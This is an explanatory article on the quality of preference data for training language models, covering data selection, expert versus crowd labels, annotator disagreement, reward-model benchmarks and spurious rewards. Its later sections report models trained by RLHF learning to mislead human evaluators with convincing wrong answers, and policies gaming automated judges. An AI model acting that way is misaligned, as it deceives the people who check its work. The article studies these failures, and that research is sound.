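A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B suggests that training on the wrong preference pairs can harm a model. Both models trained on the 64% of pairs whose responses GPT-4 scored furthest apart. On Vicuna-Bench, this raised Llama's win rate against its SFT version from 73.8% with the full data to 80.3%, but lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, so some of the difference may be chance. On the larger AlpacaEval, the same selection also helped Llama but made no difference to Qwen.

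A preference pair's usefulness can also change during training. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation between implicit margin and influence had almost disappeared by the fifth pass through the data.

A dataset's quality therefore depends partly on the model being trained, so no one can certify a dataset as good for every model. A label that prefers a false proof is wrong for any model, but whether a correctly labeled pair is worth training on depends on what the model already does well. Developers should keep the discarded pairs and score them again for the next model.

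### Does a subset beat the whole?

A smaller training set usually means fewer training steps, and stopping earlier can itself prevent overfitting. A random subset of the same size controls for this. Zhang and colleagues included one and trained every model for two passes through its data. The table gives each model's AlpacaEval win rate against its SFT version.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
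|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4's scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% chosen by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% chosen by the cheap influence method | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The 36% that this method discarded | 61.2% | 58.3% |

The random subset did no better than the full set on average, so fewer training steps can't explain the gains. The low scores for the discarded pairs also suggest that the method found a real difference between pairs.

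The trusted set gave the influence method an advantage, because it held about 12,000 pairs that the other models in the table did not train on. But adding those pairs to the full training set lowered Llama's win rate from 78.4% to 73.2%. A quarter more data of the same kind should not do harm, so this five-point drop probably shows roughly how much results vary by chance. Llama's gain from selection was larger, at nearly nine points. Qwen's gain is less certain, because training on the trusted set alone, a representative fifth of all the pairs, already gave a win rate of 67.8%.

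The gains may also be somewhat inflated because the team tuned the selection cut-offs. Their plots show how different cut-offs affect scores on the test benchmarks. If they used those scores to choose the cut-offs, the comparison favours their method over the untuned random subset.

Different models selected the data and graded the results here. GPT-4 had labeled UltraFeedback, the selection scores came from the model being trained, and Qwen3-32B judged the answers. *Less is More* has less separation between selection and grading. The small model in BeeS learns from GPT-4's labels, and the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2.0 is also a GPT-4 model, so some of the gain could come from keeping the pairs that most clearly reflect GPT-4's preferences.

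As with LIMR, a smaller final set doesn't necessarily save compute. The low-compute influence method first trains once on all the pairs and once on the trusted set. Two passes through the selected 64% bring the total to the equivalent of about 2.5 passes through the full training set, compared with 2 for training on all the pairs.

### Repairing prompts instead of discarding pairs

Training on a selected subset of the data can also make results worse. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, trained Llama-3-8B on answers to 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and got a length-adjusted win rate of 11.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Filtering the pairs by reward score lowered it to 9.0%, and an established method for selecting good prompts lowered it to 8.6%. The filtered sets were smaller, so the models probably trained for fewer steps, which may explain some of the drop.

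The team had more success rewriting vague or incomplete prompts, which tend to produce two weak answers. In their method, the policy writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o grades the prompt on seven criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and rewrites it. The policy then answers the new prompt, and the cycle can repeat up to three times. The threshold initially selected about 30% of the prompts.

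Rewriting prompts raised Llama's win rate from 11.9% to 18.8% and Mistral-7B's from 13.0% to 14.6%. The grading and rewriting cost about $0.0026 per prompt, far less than a human label. Human reviewers judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task.

The criteria accounted for part of the gain. In a separate test in which GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once, the win rate was 16.2% without the criteria and 19.5% with them.

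The choice of reward model mattered too. In the main experiment, where a single reward model both flagged weak prompts and labeled the final pairs, rewriting raised Llama's win rate by 6.9 points. When a different reward model labeled the pairs, rewriting raised it by only 2.2 points, from 11.7% to 13.9%. Most of the original gain seems to have depended on using the same model for both jobs.

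## Are expert annotators worth more than crowd workers?

A developer can also improve preference pairs by having experts, such as doctors or software engineers, label them. Experts may make fewer random errors than crowd workers, and may also avoid errors that lay people share. For example, many lay readers will miss a wrong drug dose in a fluent answer, so extra lay labels don't help. On some questions lay people can only guess, so even a large number of their labels is less useful than one correct label.

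The expert's advantage should grow as models improve, because the errors that remain are harder to see. Suppose crowd workers pick the better answer 90% of the time when the worse one has an obvious flaw, but guess when only an expert could see the flaw. Experts are right 90% of the time in both cases. If 80% of the flaws are obvious, crowd workers are right 82% of the time, and by the earlier exchange rate one expert label is worth about 1.6 crowd labels. If better models leave only 20% of the flaws obvious, crowd workers are right 58% of the time, and one expert label is worth 25 crowd labels. Those 25 labels would still give a reward model no information about the flaws that crowd workers can't see.

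This argument is not based on a measurement, but *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) gives it some support. The paper notes that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further.

### Forty thousand pairs from specialists

NVIDIA tried specialist annotation on a large scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 preference pairs with answers from 17 language models. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited the annotators for general questions, science and code, and the company Translated recruited those for other languages.

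Three to five people independently labeled each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use language models. The team removed any pair for which an annotator had said that neither answer was valid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three labels closest to one another and used their rounded average as the final label, but dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points.

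The table shows the entry requirement for each group of annotators and how well the remaining labels agreed. The agreement measure, weighted Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalizes large disagreements most. The last two columns give the accuracy of reward models trained on each group's subset alone. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can spot small errors regardless of style, and JudgeBench tests whether it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

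| Subset | Pairs | Entry requirement | Agreement | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist qualification | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

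The high agreement comes partly from the filtering. If three annotators answer 2 and two answer −2, the rule keeps only the three identical labels, so a close split becomes unanimous. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports an agreement of only 0.389 for the unfiltered ratings in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, while Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the filtered version. The filter removes careless labels, but it can also remove the label of the one annotator who noticed a mistake.

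The best reward model on RM-Bench, trained only on the pairs in other languages, scored 82.4%, and the best on JudgeBench, trained on the general, science and code pairs together, scored 73.7%. These scores are roughly ten points above the previous best results of 70.1% and 64.3%, but about half of each gain came from something other than the new data. When the team trained the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on the best older dataset, it scored 77.3% and 68.6%, about five points below the new results.

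Even those five points can't be credited to expertise alone. The prompts, the answers and the annotators all changed at once, and the new dataset has more than four times as many pairs as the older one.

Results for the separate subsets are mixed. The science pairs worked about as well as the general pairs with only a quarter as many, which may reflect better labels or more useful questions. But the highest RM-Bench score came from training on labels by annotators who had to show fluency in a language, not knowledge of a subject. The model trained only on engineers' labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest the score was low because they had asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmark tests only whether the code is correct.

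Recruiting specialists also did not remove the preference for long answers. The model trained on the general, science and code pairs picked a short correct answer over a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. For the model trained on other languages, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. General pairs made up more than half of the first model's data, so the specialists may not be responsible for its larger drop.

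The team also used the reward models to train a policy. The policy's score on Arena-Hard rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model trained on general, science and code pairs, and to 80.7 with an older NVIDIA reward model. It rose only to 69.8 with the reward model trained on other languages, even though that reward model scored higher on RM-Bench.

### Experts and lay people on the same answers

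When experts and lay people judge the same items, differences in prompts and answers can't affect the comparison. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for emotional support. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. Raters then looked for three behaviours in the replies: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame.

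Two raters from a university counseling program coded 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults rated 90 replies, including those 60, with about three people rating each. The first two columns of figures give weighted kappa. The last shows how often a majority of lay raters noticed a behaviour that both experts marked as present.

| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement of average lay and expert ratings | Cases the lay majority noticed |
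|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.53 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.41 | 60% |

Lay raters missed endorsement in 12 of the 30 confirmed cases, but reported it in only 14% of the cases where both experts said it was absent. Replies written in the role of a friend endorsed the user's view more than those written in the role of a therapist, yet lay raters found them about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). Collecting more helpfulness ratings from the same population would therefore do little to discourage endorsement.

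Averaging more lay raters makes their ratings more consistent. If one rater has reliability r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single lay rater had a reliability of 0.29 on soothing and 0.08 on endorsement. Reaching 0.8 would take averaging about 10 raters for soothing and 46 for endorsement. The average would then be a stable measure of lay opinion, but lay opinion could still differ from the experts' opinion.

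The missed cases are weaker evidence for using experts to judge endorsement than they seem, because the experts often disagreed with each other about it. With only two experts and 60 replies, their true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Endorsement can also be appropriate, such as when someone really has treated the user unfairly.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found an even larger gap between experts and crowd workers. Three experts in summarization and five crowd workers had rated each of 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 older AI systems, from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers measured agreement between the groups' median ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance,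 −0.35 for consistency with the article and −0.39 for fluency. Two judge models agreed with the experts far more than the crowd workers did on every criterion except fluency, where the models' agreement was also negative.

The crowd workers hardly distinguished between the criteria, so a summary they rated highly on one usually scored highly on the others. Their most common score was 4 on every criterion, whereas the experts' median score for fluency was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Pairwise comparisons would avoid this difference in how the two groups used the scale, since annotators only have to say which answer is better.

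At first, the crowd workers agreed with one another more than the experts did (0.49 compared with 0.41). The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 only after a second round in which they corrected their ratings. Some of the apparent value of expertise may therefore come from that second round.

### Training on expert and crowd labels

Agreement with experts doesn't measure how much better a model trained on expert labels would be. The cleanest test would be to train two reward models on identical pairs, one with expert labels and the other with crowd workers' labels. The public dataset MultiPref would suit this test well because it has labels from two crowd workers and two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field for each of about 10,000 pairs. A search of preprints found no experiment that trained on the two sets of labels separately. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, uses MultiPref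 but trains on one of the four labels, chosen at random for each pair.

*RE-PO* (2025) uses MultiPref to test an alternative to relying on credentials. It estimates the reliability of each of the 227 annotators during training and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable. The resulting models did better on AlpacaEval 2.0 than models trained with plain DPO. Developers can also select annotators by the quality of their work. Coyne points out that Anthropic chose crowd workers for its early chatbot mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations.

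The closest comparisons of models trained on expert and crowd labels come from medical text, and their results conflict. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017) trained a classifier to find sentences that describe causes or treatments of disease. On the same sentences, pooled crowd labels worked at least as well as expert labels. On a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, crowd labels led to 0.642 and expert labels to 0.638 for causes. For treatments, the scores were 0.854 with crowd labels and 0.832 with expert labels.

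In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) found a clear advantage for experts on a harder task. Annotators marked the passages in summaries of clinical trials that described the patients, treatments and outcomes. Crowd workers were usually right about the passages they marked, but they missed many that experts marked. A model trained on expert labels needed far less data to match one trained on crowd labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that their result differs from earlier ones because their task was harder and their experts had advanced medical degrees, while earlier studies used medical students.

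They also found that removing the hardest 4 to 6% of the crowd-labeled sentences slightly improved the model, so the crowd's labels on those sentences were useless or harmful. Adding a large set of crowd labels to a small set of expert ones improved results further, and the combination worked better when the experts labeled difficult passages rather than random ones. A developer with a limited budget for experts should therefore send them the items that crowd workers are likely to get wrong.

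### When experts disagree

Experts can be unreliable too. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports written by AI systems, and two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. If one report in each pair is better and the experts err independently, they must be right about 70% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. They would then be no more accurate than the typical crowd worker in the table of flip rates. But the study used only ten pairs, so the true figure could be quite different.

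Other disagreements are systematic. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and shared a rubric, but the reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention disorders. On some qualities, one psychiatrist's average rating was up to 1.69 points higher than another's on a five-point scale.

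Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible approaches. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. If they rate an answer 5, 3 and 1, the average of 3 may not match any of their considered views. Jafari and colleagues argue that developers should preserve such disagreements, since adding annotators wouldn't resolve them.

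A larger panel can still make the average more predictable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), counseling experts rated simulated therapy sessions on five scales. A single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of them. By the formula for averaging raters, the average of eight to ten such experts would have a reliability between 0.67 and 0.78. On the fifth scale, a single expert's reliability was only 0.03, and averaging ten experts would raise it to 0.24. When an average is reliable, a similar panel would give similar scores, but the experts may still apply different standards, so a developer who uses the average is choosing a compromise between them.

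Experts may also find it hard to explain their own standards. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get a small Llama model to reproduce each of nine experts' scores for business proposals. For each expert, they first adapted the model using a few of the expert's scores and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine, and for one of them exact matches fell from 31.7% to 18.3%.

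The experts had written down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have been rationalizing. A larger model might also have made better use of the same text. The experts' standards also seem to have shifted. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though the rest moved by no more than one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores.

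Lin and colleagues also found that, across the experts, the model matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Expert feedback is therefore likely to be more useful when the answer itself contains the evidence for the judgment than when experts rely on outside knowledge or taste.

### From labeling answers to writing rubrics

An expert's label applies to one answer or one pair of answers. If the expert instead writes a rubric, a model can apply it to any number of answers.

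In the emotional support study, for example, Chi and colleagues worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours in three groups. A grader first decides whether each behaviour is present. Absent behaviours score 0, and present ones score from 1 to 4 depending on their strength. Each group's score is the average of its three behaviour scores.

Suppose a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner and obviously doesn't care about them. Reply A says that this sounds painful and that the friend is clearly selfish and doesn't value them. Reply B also says that it sounds painful, but asks whether something might have come up. A grader might score the replies like this:

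| Group | Behaviours | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | Treats the feelings as understandable; calms distress; affirms the user's worth | 2, 0, 0 (average 0.67) | 2, 0, 0 (average 0.67) |
| Reframing | Offers another interpretation; explains the reaction; gently questions the user's moral judgment | 0, 0, 0 (average 0) | 3, 0, 0 (average 1.00) |
| Endorsing | Agrees with the user's judgment of others; agrees about the cause; intensifies the emotion | 3, 2, 0 (average 1.67) | 0, 0, 0 (average 0) |

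To train a policy on these grades, a developer has to combine them into one number. Adding the grades for soothing and reframing and subtracting the grade for endorsing would give −1.00 for Reply A and 1.67 for Reply B. Choosing the weights requires a judgment about what good support looks like, and a developer might not want to penalize every endorsement. Chi and colleagues used their rubric to measure replies, not to train a model.

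Two judge models applied the rubric to 8,930 replies, each making about 80,000 decisions on whether a behaviour was present. At five minutes per reply, one expert would have needed more than 700 hours. The study's experts instead helped write the criteria and checked the judges on a sample of 60 replies.

However, a flaw in a rubric affects every grade, so it produces systematic errors. The news summaries may be an example. Haldar and colleagues gave their judge models the same definition of fluency that the human experts had used, which includes having no formatting problems or capitalization errors. The summaries were entirely in lower case. The experts still gave most of them full marks, and seem to have made an unwritten exception for the missing capitals. The judges usually gave lower scores and matched the experts on only 13% and 25% of summaries. The researchers suspect that the rubric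 contributed to this disagreement.

Such a flaw is easier to fix in a rubric than in a set of labels. The developer can add a sentence about capital letters and have the model grade everything again, whereas human annotators would have to relabel each summary. But a rubric can't settle a disagreement about what to value. The three psychiatrists disagreed even with a shared rubric, and a developer who asked each of them to write one might get three different policies.

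Training on written criteria can improve a model's answers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning with a separate description of what to reward for each prompt. In a small blind comparison, the majority of human annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of cases and the original model's in 8.7%, with the rest tied. The annotators were not experts, so they may have missed errors that an expert would catch. The result also doesn't show that experts write better criteria than other people or models do. Testing that would require training the same model on the same prompts with criteria from each of these sources, then having experts who wrote none of the criteria compare the answers.

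## Can consistent labels still measure the wrong thing?

Suppose three annotators have to pick the more helpful answer in each pair, and all three always pick the longer one. They agree on every pair, but if the longer answer is more helpful in only 60% of pairs, 40% of their labels are wrong. Their labels are perfectly reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result, but they have poor validity because they measure length instead of helpfulness. Hiring more annotators with the same habit wouldn't reduce the error.

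Filtering can also produce high agreement, as it did with HelpSteer3-Preference. A similar filter in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878 without any annotator changing a label.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examines the labels that such filters remove. Annotators preferred different answers in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

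The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
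| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a sensible person could prefer either. The researchers found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and concluded that most disagreements reflect differences of view. The last row is the closest thing to a count of mistakes. It covers pairs in which an answer contained a fault that some annotators may have missed and others may have thought minor.

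The true share of mistakes could be higher. The researchers inferred the causes afterwards from the text and agreed only moderately about them (kappa was just under 0.6). Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a careless click can look like a matter of taste. Asking the same annotators about the same pairs again would help to separate mistakes from differences in taste.

Ordinary reward models don't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when people disagree about which is better. The researchers trained one on MultiPref's majority labels and tested whether small score differences identified divided pairs. When they compared a divided pair with an agreed pair, the divided pair had the smaller difference only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label didn't help. A reward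 model that also predicted how much opinions would vary identified the divided pair 62% of the time, with no loss of accuracy in predicting the preferences themselves.

Judge models had the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge model picked a winner in 74% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When annotators were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused it, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer whose policy is to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal will therefore lose points on a benchmark that uses such a judge.

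### When the average suits nobody

Suppose half of the annotators want an answer of about 50 words and half want about 350, and each person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal. For an answer of L words, the average reward is

−½(L − 50)² − ½(L − 350)² = −(L − 200)² − 22,500

The best answer on average has 200 words, which is 150 words from what either group wants. More labels would only give a more precise estimate of this compromise. If people instead care only about getting an answer very close to their ideal, the average has two peaks, and the policy will favor whichever group is larger.

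A single reward model also can't represent the two groups. Suppose the groups are the same size, and one picks the long answer 90% of the time while the other picks it 10% of the time. Together they pick it half the time, so the reward model does best by scoring the two answers equally, as if everyone were indifferent. Its average penalty per pair can't fall below 0.693, however much data it gets. A model given each annotator's group could reach 0.325. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model always has some irreducible error of this kind when preferences come from a mixture of different groups. Their method learns several reward functions from ordinary preference pairs and weights them by context.

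### Labels with no preference behind them

Modeling groups separately helps only if their members have preferences to model. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels express no stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people asked the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers. Some people answer only because someone asked, while others form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out.

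The most direct evidence comes from PRISM, where some participants rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these involved no real preference, 14 involved a preference formed on the spot, and 4 came from confusion or inattention. Only one seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view. These judgments are the researchers' interpretations. Because the sample contained only inconsistent cases, it can't show how common the problem is.

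Wording affected ratings too. PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, contains three pairs of prompts that make essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

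The paper's most striking result concerns majority labels. For each annotator and each harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the team calculated

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that annotator's ratings were drawn at random

Annotators below the median on this measure rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. The team then simulated five-person panels that decided by majority vote whether a prompt was harmful. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority decision for 18.6% of prompts.

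The strongest reply is that this measure penalizes good judgment, because prompts within a theme range from mild to severe and a careful annotator's ratings should vary. Suppose one annotator rates five increasingly severe prompts 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, while another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 14 and 800. If both annotators' ratings vary about equally across the whole dataset, the second counts as far less consistent, although they may be better at telling mild prompts from severe ones. Ratings close to 100 also leave little room to vary, which could partly explain why "consistent" annotators seem stricter.

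The paper's appendix gives another reason for caution. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped the verdicts on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half also flipped 11. Any two groups whose average ratings differ by 13 points will disagree about borderline prompts. The natural baseline would be the number of verdicts that flip with a random half of the annotators, which the appendix doesn't report.

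Many of the differences between annotators also seem to be stable. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, found that personalized predictions of harm ratings were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus. That would be hard to explain if most ratings were arbitrary. The dataset covers only English prompts and annotators in the United States, and the annotators rated prompts, not models' answers.

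Ghafouri and colleagues answer other objections by saying that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They concede that nobody has shown whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model. The repeated ratings are good evidence that some labels express no stable preference, but the 18.6% figure is much weaker evidence of how much those labels distort the majority's verdicts.

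Checking for unstable labels by repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would cost only $250, by the paper's estimate. But this check would miss annotators who always choose the longer answer, because they would give the same labels again.

### Ratings and comparisons

The unstable labels in PRISM and PluriHarms were all ratings on a 100-point scale. Choosing between two answers might be easier, particularly when one is clearly better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* allows a comparison of rating and choosing because its annotators did both on the same prompts and answers. They first rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose which answer was better and by how much. They could not declare a tie but could reject both answers as invalid.

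The two kinds of label mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preferences and the differences in helpfulness ratings. This may overstate how well the formats agree in general, since people who have just rated two answers will probably try to choose consistently. But comparisons captured finer differences, as annotators still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of the cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating. They also preferred the second answer more often than the first (41.6% versus 36.5%), which could reflect the order of the answers or a real difference in quality.

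Wang and colleagues then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, giving strong preferences more weight | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

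Whether annotators gave ratings or comparisons made little difference once training used the strength of each preference, which is unsurprising if the two measure nearly the same thing. Neither format will help an annotator who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong.

### Approval can reward persuasive errors

Mistakes that annotators miss can become more common during training, because a policy gets the same reward for a convincing wrong answer as for a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this by giving people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered difficult reading questions from the QuALITY dataset or programming problems from the APPS dataset. RLHF didn't make the models better at either task, but it made their answers more convincing. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose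 by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. People with more time to check might have caught more errors.

Developers can't tell from an approval score alone whether a model has become more accurate or its wrong answers have become more convincing. Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 64% of them, the approval rate rises to 77%. It would also rise to 77% if people judged answers as before and accuracy increased from 50% to 74%.

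Later studies have found more extreme versions of the problem with automated graders. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. In one, a policy was trained against a judge model that approved a generic opening phrase, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, a reward model scored the individual steps of a policy's reasoning, and 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers. A person would immediately see that "Thought Process:" is a useless answer, but errors that fool people are harder to find because the people checking the results may miss them too.

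Gupta and Joshi conclude, in line with *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

### What a reward model benchmark can show

If approval is unreliable, a developer might instead test the reward model on pairs whose correct labels are known. For some time RewardBench was the standard test for this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. Scores were positively correlated overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks could rise, fall or stay about the same.

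The discrepancy can be large for individual models. PPE Correctness, in the table below, tests whether a reward model prefers verifiably correct answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.2 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| OffsetBias, 8 billion | 89.0 | 64.1 | 71.3 | 63.5 |
| Older Skywork model, 27 billion | 94.3 | 61.9 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
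| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 95.1 | 64.4 | 75.4 | 70.2 |

Of the four models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score is the best at recognizing correct answers. The Skywork team built that model and chose the newer benchmarks, so its high scores on them warrant some caution, but the older models' results also conflict with one another.

One reason may be that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. Developers may have been making small adjustments that suited one test. The scores in the comparison of ratings and preferences also all lie between 91 and 94, where RewardBench is least informative, so the one- or two-point differences between label formats may not matter in practice.

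Good scores on several benchmarks are stronger evidence, but they still don't establish that a reward model will train a better policy. With NVIDIA's specialist-labeled data, for example, the reward model with the higher RM-Bench score produced the policy that did worse on Arena-Hard.

### Gains from random rewards

A policy can improve for reasons unrelated to its feedback, so testing the trained policy directly may not show whether the feedback was good, even in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

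| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| The correct answer to a single training problem | 26.0 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 points |
| An answer inside the requested box | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced. Llama and OLMo models, however, mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained on random or incorrect rewards.

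Much of the Qwen model's gain came from using a skill it already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

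Random rewards should push the model in no particular direction on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token with a probability of 0.01 can't rise above 0.012. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the cap would be 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never stops it from rising. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

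In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It reproduced none of the problems in a benchmark released later. The standard chat format had also lowered the model's initial score, so much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy it already had without that format. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

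*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which examined the model's internal layers, also argues that such rewards activate memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether contamination is the explanation, because the training data in its experiments is not among Qwen's listed sources. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are and provides no useful signal.

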